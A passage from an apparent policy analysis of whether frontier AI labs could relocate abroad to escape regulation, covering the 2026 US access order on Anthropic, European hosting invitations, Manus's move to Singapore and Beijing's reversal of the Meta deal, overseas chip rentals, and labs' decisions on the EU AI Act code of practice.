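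The June order also bears on one reader's doubt that moving intellectual property abroad would be illegal, given that export controls did not seem to cover model weights. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described an "export control directive" that barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

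The order restricted the use of the models, not the transfer of weights, so it doesn't settle the legal question. But a government that won't let foreigners use a model is unlikely to let the company copy it to a server in Munich. Such an order would also make working abroad nearly pointless, because a lab that had moved to Munich could not have let its German engineers use the model they were supposed to improve. The controls took effect within a day. Washington lifted them within three weeks, according to an Anthropic statement carried by MLex (2026).

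Another suggestion was that a lab could move to Europe and keep renting data centres in the United States. This would be far cheaper than shipping chips, and it might help with a lesser problem such as a hostile state attorney general. It would offer little protection from the federal government, which could order the cloud companies to stop serving the lab. The lab might even be worse off, since it would now be a foreign company seeking access to American technology.

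The objection about new hardware is harder to answer. One reader argued that over two years or more, the location of today's chips hardly matters compared with where new ones go, so a lab could move gradually by sending new orders abroad. Redwood Research replies that the US government could still put pressure on the manufacturers, and that even a gradual departure would provoke a substantial backlash. Labs do have ordinary reasons to build abroad, though. A speaker in a discussion published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, suggested that they might like to depend less on one country and to protect themselves against a political backlash at home. The speaker said a foreign site's appeal to labs depends on whether they can get it running faster.

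A lab could therefore acquire a good deal of foreign compute without planning to leave, and it would then lose less if it later left. The president would still have the same power over its money and weights. Two years is also a long time to prepare an exit in an industry where the leading lab changes so often.

People can move more freely than companies. Mistral, the French AI company, has many staff from Meta and Google DeepMind, and the US government has let firms like it recruit from American labs and buy American chips. The post's author accepted this, but replied that the recruits can't bring their old employer's weights, money or chips. Recruitment seems the most likely way for expertise to leave the United States, but it produces new labs that start from behind and doesn't let a leading lab keep its lead in another country.

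One sceptic thought a frontier lab would have nowhere to go, because any country rich enough to host it is either a great power or dependent on one. Another writer was less sure, and named Saudi Arabia as a possible host if the lab could find the money.

Raising the money might be the harder part. A reader citing Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, put venture capital investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the US and $58 billion in Europe. Such totals vary with what they include, but *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone had raised $141.1 billion by October 2026, more than twice that European figure. Its share sale the next month raised another $81 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

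A lab in Paris could in principle make up for the funding gap between Europe and the United States by raising money from American investors, unless the president used the emergency law to block the investment. Redwood Research notes that the government has already used that law to restrict American investment in chips abroad.

### What a year's delay does to a lead

Suppose Lab A leads its nearest American rival, Lab B, by three months, about as long a lead as any lab has held since GPT-4. The other numbers in this example are invented. A is free to move abroad, but it works at a third of its normal pace for eighteen months while it rebuilds. It makes six months of progress instead of eighteen, so the move sets it back a year. The example favors A by assuming that the rule it wants to escape stops applying on the day the move begins.

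| Rule that A wants to escape | A's position after 18 months if it stays | A's position after 18 months if it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Slows all American labs by a tenth | 3 months ahead of B | 7.2 months behind B |
| Halves the pace of all American labs | 3 months ahead of B | Level with B |
| Stops all work at A alone | 15 months behind B | 9 months behind B |

Under the mildest rule, B makes 16.2 months of progress while A makes six, and A loses first place early in the sixth month. Once settled abroad, A gains only a tenth of a month on B each month, so it needs another six years to catch up. A would have needed a starting lead of 10.2 months to finish the move without falling behind. Only GPT-4's lead would have been long enough, so the post's exception for a lab that is extremely far ahead is narrow.

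If a rule halved the pace of progress, however, A would finish the move level with B and then pull ahead. Two years after starting the move, it would have regained the three-month lead it could have kept by staying. If the government stopped A's work entirely, moving would be the better choice within the eighteen months, though A would fall behind either way. But a government that considers AI dangerous enough to impose such severe rules is also the least likely to let the lab take its models abroad.

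This is why Redwood Research concludes that labs can't use the threat of relocation to bargain. Officials would have to believe that the lab could leave and that it would gain by leaving. Officials themselves control whether it can leave, and under any moderate rule it would lose more than it gained. Smaller threats are more believable. A lab can put its next data centre or its next few hundred jobs in another country without losing much ground to competitors, and officials who care about jobs and investment may make concessions to prevent it.

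### The German and Austrian invitations

Foreign politicians gave Anthropic several chances in 2026 to show interest in leaving the United States. The first came after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's services. Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesman for the Social Democrats, the junior party in Germany's coalition, wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. DW's *AI* (2026) reported in March that he urged them to offer Anthropic a base in a major city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich. He also proposed an alliance of European investors, including pension funds, and a guarantee that the Commission and leading European countries would work with the company.

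Mieves had no offer of his own and was asking governments to make one. He told DW that the chance of success was low and that he wanted Europeans "to think much bigger". Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, called the proposal a "very, very nice idea" but unrealistic. He said that Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's main investors, that the company is deeply embedded in American cloud infrastructure and capital markets, and that a move might endanger its contracts and liquidity.

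Abbou thought Anthropic's commercial ties would keep it in the United States even without export controls or other action by the president. He also questioned whether it had much reason to leave, since demand for its products was soaring despite the loss of government work. "It's not like they can pack their cases and jump on a plane," he said. He preferred setting up a European AI lab in collaboration with Anthropic. The lab might keep European researchers from leaving for American firms, and it would give Europe some of the expertise Mieves wanted without Anthropic having to move. Anthropic did not respond to DW's requests for comment.

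In June, after the order on foreign access, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suits this company", according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. He did not explain how the arrangement would work, and he acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible. Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters.

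Pröll's letter was vague, and the milder readings of it would not have solved his problem. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) listed a European subsidiary, an arrangement to store data in Europe and an equity stake as possible meanings. Under any of these, Anthropic would have remained an American company, and the Commerce Department could have sent it the same order. European employees and customers would still have been foreign nationals. Anthropic had switched the models off for Americans too, to be sure of complying. Only a full relocation would have put the models beyond such an order, and the parts of Pröll's letter that Reuters quoted did not ask for one.

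The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* read Austria's proposal as a bid for Anthropic's headquarters. It judged this unrealistic because the Trump administration was likely to retaliate and because Anthropic was "deeply patriotic", with a stand against mass surveillance that concerned Americans and not foreigners. The patriotism is a journalist's impression, but a lab may stay for reasons unrelated to competition or law. The Decoder thought Europe had a little leverage, because American labs count on European revenue to help pay for training and data centres. However, they can earn that revenue while based in San Francisco.

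The June order also prompted the libertarian commentator Thomas Knapp to call openly for AI labs to leave the United States. In the Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, he argued that computer code is speech, that AI models are code, and that the government therefore has no right to control them. He did not expect Washington to respect freedom of speech, so he wanted AI firms to move their legal seats and operations to a country that would promise not to interfere. He warned that if they didn't, competitors elsewhere would do the work instead.

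Knapp did not name such a country or discuss how a firm would get its chips and weights past the export controls he was complaining about. The precedent he cited supports fighting the controls from within the United States instead. He says opponents of export controls on encryption software won in the 1990s with the help of American courts. Anthropic took a position much closer to the government's in its statement of 12 June. It objected to the order and called it a misunderstanding, but said it was complying, and it supported a government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. The statement did not suggest that anyone should leave.

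### Britain's offer and Anthropic's foreign offices

Britain mostly asked Anthropic for less than a relocation. Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026) cites an April Financial Times report that the government hoped to benefit from the company's quarrel with the Pentagon, with proposals ranging from a bigger London office to a dual stock listing. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* quotes a person familiar with the plans who called the dual listing "the dream". Officials planned to present the proposals to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he visited in late May. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, went further and invited the company to move to the city, which he said could provide a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment".

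Anthropic did expand in London. IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) reported that by 16 April the company had chosen an office with 800 seats, about four times the staff it then had in the city. That was eleven days after the news of the British proposals and more than a month before Amodei's planned visit. Companies seldom secure an office of that size in eleven days, so the search had probably begun before the news. The government had already been courting Anthropic for some weeks, which may have had a small influence.

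Anthropic had also been looking for office space before its dispute with the Pentagon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025) reported that it wanted around 25,000 square feet in Dublin in December 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Seeks New Manhattan Office Space in NYC Expansion* (2026) reported that a month later it was seeking between 250,000 and 450,000 square feet in Manhattan. Anthropic was probably not preparing to leave the United States if it wanted at least ten times as much space in New York as in Dublin.

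Competition explains these offices better than a wish to leave the United States does. OpenAI was looking for a similar amount of space in Dublin, and it announced its first permanent London office shortly before Anthropic's expansion there. CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new office is in a district that also houses Google DeepMind and Meta, so the labs will be recruiting in the same area.

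The pattern continued in the autumn. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had opened an office in Singapore, its fifth in the Asia-Pacific region, five months after OpenAI put about $235 million into a laboratory there. In the same month, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) described reported plans for a joint venture between Anthropic and Hg, a private equity firm, with hubs in London and Berlin. Mieves had suggested that Anthropic move to Berlin, but a consultancy there would sell its technology to Europeans without freeing the company from American law.

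When the June order came, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had a pressing reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which Semafor observed was difficult with a key product off the market. The sale then tied it more closely to the United States. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, shows that it was still a Delaware company with its head office in San Francisco and had applied to list on Nasdaq in New York. British investors got a modest version of the dual listing through an investment platform that the company appointed to reach them as part of the American sale, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*.

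By then a move would have been very hard to finance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. By Dina's figures, the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, around a sixth of that sum. If it had left the country, it would have had to honour, renegotiate or break those commitments while it looked for new suppliers and investors.

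Anthropic has not said whether it ever considered leaving the United States, so its reasons for staying can only be inferred. Its coming share sale, its American customers and its founders' loyalties could each have been enough. Competition would also have discouraged a move. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A company that expects this has a strong reason not to spend a year moving its data centres.

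## Manus and Chinese labs: moving abroad to keep up

No leading American lab has left the United States, but the Chinese AI company Manus moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore in June 2025. Six months later it agreed to sell itself to Meta, and the Chinese government then had the sale reversed. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as screening CVs or analysing shares with little supervision. It builds the agent on other companies' models and is not a frontier lab. Larger Chinese developers have mostly stayed in China and rented chips abroad.

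### What Manus moved

Xiao Hong founded Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in 2022 and launched the Manus agent in March 2025. By April the company had raised $75 million at a valuation of nearly $500 million, in a round led by the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Benchmark. In June its co-founder Zhang Tao told a conference in Singapore that the company now had its headquarters there and offices in Tokyo and California, according to Malay Mail (2025).

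Much of the legal structure was already in place. Butterfly Effect had registered a Singapore company in August 2023, owned by a parent in the Cayman Islands (zhangxinyue, 2025, *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore*). Marina Zhang (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at the University of Technology Sydney, writes that operational control passed from the Beijing company to the Singapore one by mid-2025. About 40 core engineers moved too. She says they were a third of the workforce and that the company laid off the rest.

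The company completed the move within four months of the product's launch. This mostly meant moving staff and filing paperwork, because the agent relied on models that other companies had trained.

### Why it moved

Manus said only that it had adjusted some teams to improve "operational efficiency", according to TechNode (2025). People close to the company gave more specific reasons, mostly to do with American rules. One told zhangxinyue that Manus's work had slowed because it could not get the newest Nvidia chips. Investors thought it had to leave China to keep building on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Shen Meng, an analyst, said that agent companies rely on a range of foreign models, which makes them more exposed to such restrictions than model developers.

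Access to American investment was another reason to move. A US rule in force since January 2025 restricts American investment in some Chinese AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Republican senator John Cornyn attacked Benchmark in May 2025 for backing Manus. A Singapore address could also help with customers, since being seen as a Chinese AI company can complicate partnerships in the US and Europe, according to KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups*. KrASIA added that Manus reportedly wanted less exposure to China's tightening regulations.

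The chip shortage is the most direct evidence of competitive pressure, since it reportedly slowed Manus down. But the source is anonymous, and a company that builds on other companies' models needs fewer chips than one that trains its own. Access to American models is a more convincing reason, because an agent cut off from the best models would soon have looked worse than its rivals. The desire for American capital may have had little to do with rivals, since the founders were also seeking a multi-billion-dollar sale, according to Marina Zhang.

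Moving could remove at least part of the problem for Manus because the American restrictions, unlike the EU's AI Act, depended largely on where a company was based and who owned it. HeyGen, an AI video company, had already gone further by moving from Shenzhen to Los Angeles and asking its Chinese investors to sell their stakes to American ones.

### How Beijing undid the sale

By the end of 2025 Manus reported annual recurring revenue of $100 million, growing at 20 per cent a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Meta announced in December that it would buy the company, for about $2 billion. A Meta spokesperson promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

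The Chinese government's first reported action came after this announcement, half a year after Manus had moved its headquarters. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry began examining whether Manus had developed its core technology in China and, if so, whether taking it abroad had complied with China's export controls. In March officials called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Reuters. On 27 April China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

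The commission acted under foreign investment rules that took effect in 2021. The Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that these rules cover direct and indirect purchases that give a foreigner control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field. Officials can order the parties to undo a deal, and they look more at where a business's technology, staff and data came from than at where its holding company is based. Manus's founders were Chinese, and its engineers had done the original work in China.

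Zhou infers that the officials behind the ban probably worried about losing technology and data, disliked what looked like an attempt to evade Chinese rules, and did not want to strengthen a large American competitor. If he is right about the last motive, rivalry between China and the United States helped stop a deal that competition between companies had encouraged.

Meta had said in March that the purchase met all legal requirements, but it began to separate the businesses soon after the ban. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August a group of former investors, not including Benchmark, bought Manus back for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported that Tencent,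 the Chinese technology company, took over Benchmark's old stake and became the largest shareholder. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since 29 December 2025, partly to satisfy regulators.

The exit bans probably gave Beijing much of its leverage. Manus had already cut most of its Chinese operations, so officials had few local assets to threaten, but the founders were among the people Meta was paying for.

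Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September 2026, still under its founders. On 8 October it announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. The investors were mostly Chinese. Xiao and Ji can travel again, and the overseas headquarters is still in Singapore, but all 17 jobs the company advertised that day were in Beijing, according to *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. A person close to the deal told the paper that regulators had got what they wanted, because they had stopped the sale and Chinese capital now dominated the company.

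The dispute does not seem to have ruined Manus commercially. The company released the second version of its agent, aimed at overseas users, four weeks after regaining its independence. The higher valuation is weaker evidence of success, because Chinese investors were enthusiastic about AI companies in general at the time.

### Chinese limits on leaving

Beijing has since made it riskier for others to follow Manus. The planning agency said in April that it would look much more closely at foreign investment in Chinese AI companies, and *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on the country's technology founders.

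Under new border rules that took effect on 15 September, officials can stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken the rules on importing or exporting technology in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. The rules are not specific to AI, but they could plausibly apply to an engineer who takes a Chinese lab's methods to a foreign employer. The consultancy Trivium called them a further sign of how serious China is about keeping key technology and knowledge at home. Officials had already barred Xiao and Ji from leaving in March, before the rules took effect.

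China may also be tightening control over the models themselves. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, describes both the Chinese and US governments as wanting more say over when frontier systems are released and who may use them.

Some Chinese developers have found foreign capital without moving abroad. The newsletter taocomms contrasted Manus with Zhipu and MiniMax, which train their own models and both arranged to list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Listing there gave the two companies access to international investors and kept them under Chinese control, but it did not improve their access to chips.

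### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese lab can use restricted chips by moving only part of its computing abroad. For example, a developer in Beijing can rent capacity in a Malaysian data centre whose owner bought its Nvidia chips legally. The developer's engineers send over the training data, run the job remotely and copy the finished model weights back. Its headquarters, staff and owners stay in China, and the chips never enter the country. This was legal for most of 2026 because US export controls restricted the sale or transfer of chips to Chinese companies but largely didn't cover using them over the internet.

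Chinese companies use a lot of such capacity in Southeast Asia. The New York Times counted 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them, according to Faisal's (2026) summary in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*. The customers include Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. By the end of September 2026, American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies that build, supply and run these sites.

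Large data centres in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, have become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026). Some of this capacity presumably runs finished models rather than training new ones, so the number of data centres is only a rough guide to how much training has moved abroad.

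After the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, American officials looked more closely at how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, was mapping these rentals. In November, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces suggest which chips a lab used, but they can't show whether it rented the chips abroad or smuggled them in.

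A lab loses far less time by renting than by moving entirely, because its researchers keep working where they are. But the lab then depends on suppliers that the US government can regulate.

### How Washington responded

US policy both loosened and tightened during 2026. In January the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider licences case by case for some sales to China, including those of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. This gave Chinese labs less reason to go abroad for those chips.

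On 31 May the bureau confirmed that a licence requirement from November 2023 still covered subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they were, according to the law blog CM Trade Law (2026). Reuters had raised the question of whether Chinese companies could buy Blackwell chips without a licence through their operations in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). This possibility arose after the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on global chip exports. Even with the licence requirement, a Chinese company could still rent chips that someone else owned.

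On 16 November the bureau moved to close that route as well. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, sets out the two main parts of the rule:

- Suppliers need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries, if it exceeds 12 million units of a measure of computing power called aggregate TPP. An Nvidia H100, a chip announced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them.
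- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

The rule was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register. Data centres that already served Chinese customers would then have 90 days, until at least mid-February 2027, to get a licence. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the bureau called the change a "logical extension" of the existing licence requirement.

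Four days before the restriction, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described Chinese AI companies hurrying to reserve overseas capacity because they feared new curbs. Reserving capacity costs money, so the rush is better evidence of how much they valued the chips than a public complaint would be. It is less clear that they were thinking of rivals, since a company with no competitors would also stock up before an expected shortage, though waiting would hurt it less.

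The remote-access requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a Chinese lab cannot avoid it by renting computing power in another country. The lab could try to stop being a Chinese company, as Manus did, but Beijing's response to Manus shows that it may act against companies that try this.

### Why a frontier lab would find it harder

Manus shows that a small company can change countries quickly when it builds on other companies' models. It moved about 40 engineers and could keep using the same American models from Singapore. A frontier lab employs far more people and would also have to move or replace its data centres. Its model weights are among its most valuable assets, and the ones its government would most want to keep in the country.

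Where a company moves matters even more than its size. Manus moved closer to American chips, models, investors and customers, which gave it some chance of gaining on its competitors. Chinese labs that rent in Johor are also trying to reach American technology. No company in these cases gave up the best available suppliers to avoid a rule at home. An American lab that left to escape US restrictions would risk losing access to the suppliers, investors and customers that Manus moved toward.

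Manus also had time to move abroad, which a frontier lab probably would not get. Beijing took no reported action until Meta's offer showed how valuable the company was. Marina Zhang argues that such a restructuring works only until a firm becomes important enough for the state to intervene. A frontier lab is already that important, and the US president has legal powers to stop its departure before it begins.

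The case is weaker evidence that a government can make a company move back. The Chinese order prohibited a sale to a foreign buyer but did not require Manus to leave Singapore, where its overseas headquarters remains. A company that moved and never sought a foreign owner might have stayed abroad and kept its American investors. But Manus's founders, who were Chinese citizens, went back to Beijing when officials called them, and the executives of an American lab that moved abroad would also have to consider whether they could ever safely return home.

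## Signing or refusing the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which Altman had said in 2023 might force OpenAI out of Europe, began to bind developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission had published a code of practice describing how developers could meet their new duties. Signing was voluntary, but developers had to meet the duties either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

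### What the code asks

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every company that provides a general-purpose model. Under these chapters, a company documents its model and adopts a policy for obeying EU copyright law.

The safety and security chapter applies only to the few models that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A lab that follows the chapter writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The lab examines each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control.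 It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, adds safeguards if it isn't, and protects the model weights from theft. It also reports to the AI Office on the models it releases and on serious incidents.

The leading labs already did some of what the code requires. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presented signing as reinforcing measures the company had pioneered, including its own safety framework. That framework lets OpenAI relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. For such a lab, the safety chapter probably added only a modest cost. The main change was that officials could now check promises the lab had previously made only to the public.

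### What a signature is worth

Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance another way. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the matters the chapter covers.

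The European Commission also offered signatories a lenient first year. If they had not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them bring models to the EU market "without delays". That promise had some value because AI labs' leads over one another are so short. The law firm William Fry warned in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this leniency might create a two-tier system that protected only signatories.

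The difference between signing and refusing was smaller than William Fry suggested, because the Commission could not yet punish anyone. Its powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls began only on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Refusing was likely to matter more after that date. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025).

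### Who signed and who refused

France's Mistral was the first to commit to the code. OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, the day after the code came out, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI said that signing reflected its commitment to "providing capable, accessible, and secure AI models for Europeans". In the same announcement, it called EU countries "amongst our top markets globally" and launched a European sales and investment drive that included data centres, school programmes and partnerships with governments.

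A week later, Meta refused to sign. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quoted its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers". He also complained that the code went beyond the Act. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that he thought it would slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies.

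Anthropic had announced by 22 July that it would sign the code. It said the code advanced "the principles of transparency, safety and accountability", which it had long supported, and that flexible safety standards could preserve innovation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said his company would probably sign too. "Our goal is to find a way to be supportive," he told Reuters, in an interview republished by BHRRC, a business and human rights organisation.

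Google was much less enthusiastic than Anthropic. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it worried that the Act and the code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". It objected to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. It signed hoping that the code would give Europeans access to good AI tools "as they become available".

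On 31 July xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It said it "supports AI safety" but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions an overreach. The next day the Commission named 26 companies as early signatories, Kroet (2025) reported. It has not since added Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba to its list.

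### How much rivals explain

Access to the European market gives a lab a reason to obey the AI Act but not to sign the code, since Meta could keep selling in the EU without signing as long as it met the same legal duties. Signing made it easier to prove compliance, which was probably worth most to companies that sell AI to other businesses and to governments, because those buyers may ask for proof. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell to such buyers on a large scale. Meta earns most of its money from ads on its social networks, and few advertisers would ask whether it had signed.

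OpenAI committed to signing before any other American lab had, which suggests that it was not afraid of losing ground by doing so. The commitment was conditional on approval by the AI Board, which represents EU governments, but not on competitors signing too. A lab that expected the code to slow it down by months would have had good reason to wait for its competitors.

Google's announcement is better evidence that rivals mattered, since its first sentence mentions that "U.S. model providers" were signing. By then, refusing would have left Google under closer scrutiny than OpenAI while the two competed for the same business customers. Google's worry about trade secrets also concerns competitors, who are most likely to profit from them. But Google may have mentioned the other signatories as a courtesy, or to reassure the US government that it was not the only company giving in to the EU. Bertuzzi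 reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

When Meta refused to sign the code on 18 July, it did not know that it would be the only leading American lab to reject it entirely. Only Mistral and OpenAI are known to have committed to signing by then. Anthropic, Google and xAI announced their decisions over the next two weeks, and Meta still did not sign. It evidently thought that signing would be worse for it than being the exception.

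Meta may have refused to sign because it released the weights of its Llama models at the time, and a company has little control over a model once others have downloaded it. But Mistral also publishes open-weight models, and it was the first to sign. Copyright doesn't fully explain the refusal either, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while facing lawsuits over their training data. Meta's long record of disputes with the EU over privacy and competition law may have made it more willing to refuse. Kaplan's statement was mostly about legal uncertainty. Since the Act already bound its rivals in Europe, Meta probably disliked the rule itself more than it feared falling behind them.

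Tech Policy Press argued that companies could also use the possibility of refusing as leverage before anyone signed, because some in the EU had made Big Tech signatures "the currency of the Code's success". Google acknowledged that the final text supported Europe's economic goals better than the first version had. This leverage depended on the Commission's wish for well-known signatories, so it would have existed even if the labs had not been competing with one another.

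### Late launches in Europe

A lab that objects to European rules can also hold back a product while selling others. It can reverse this partial exit from the market within days. Late launches are hard to interpret, though, because companies often introduce products country by country for ordinary commercial reasons.

Meta's AI agent Muse, which can book trips and buy things for its users, came out in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December, 90 days later. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*, reports that Muse had reached Britain, which is outside the EU, only two weeks before that. European law, including the AI Act, therefore explains at most two weeks of the delay, unless Meta was holding back the British launch because of Britain's similar privacy rules. No public evidence ties the December date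 to a rival's launch. The launch does confirm that a company can bring a major AI product to Europe without signing the code.

Anthropic's models for cybersecurity are a less clear case. On 17 April 2026 the Commission said that they were not yet available in the EU and that it was discussing them with the company (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). In early May OpenAI launched a plan to equip European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure with its own advanced models. OpenAI was courting customers that Anthropic was not yet serving, a usual consequence of withholding a product. But Landauro's report gives neither a reason for the absence nor a date for a European release, so it is unclear how long the gap lasted or whether OpenAI's plan shortened it. Anthropic had a clear safety reason to be careful about who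 got models that are good at finding ways into computer systems. In June, an American order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's newest models.

The Commission considered Anthropic bound by its commitments under the code even if it withheld a product. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the code obliged the company to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". If the Commission can enforce this interpretation, a signatory gains less by withholding a model than a company that never signed would.

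Anthropic took the opposite approach to a different European rule. When new transparency duties took effect in August 2026, it signed a second code and began putting machine-readable marks on the text and images its Claude models generate. It did this worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. A lab that expected the marks to drive customers to its rivals would have confined them to the EU. Anthropic probably thought that few customers would leave, or that running two versions would be more trouble than it was worth.

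### The campaign to delay the Act

In July 2025, shortly before the code came out, some European companies were among about 45 signatories who asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to postpone the AI Act for two years. They feared that strict rules would drive talent and capital to more lenient places, according to the investor site GuruFocus. Mistral was one of the signatories, and days later it became the first leading developer to commit to the code. These positions are compatible, since a company can want a law postponed and still choose the easiest way to comply with it.

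Their argument had the same weakness as the warnings about California's SB 1047, because a company that moved away would still have to obey the Act when it sold in the EU. The Act could hurt smaller companies more, though, since a fixed legal bill takes a larger share of a small budget. In an interview earlier that year, cited by Tech Policy Press, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had himself argued that Europe suffered mainly from a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not from regulation.

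The Commission rejected the request, but the EU later changed the timetable in a law known as the AI Omnibus. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported the new dates in August 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
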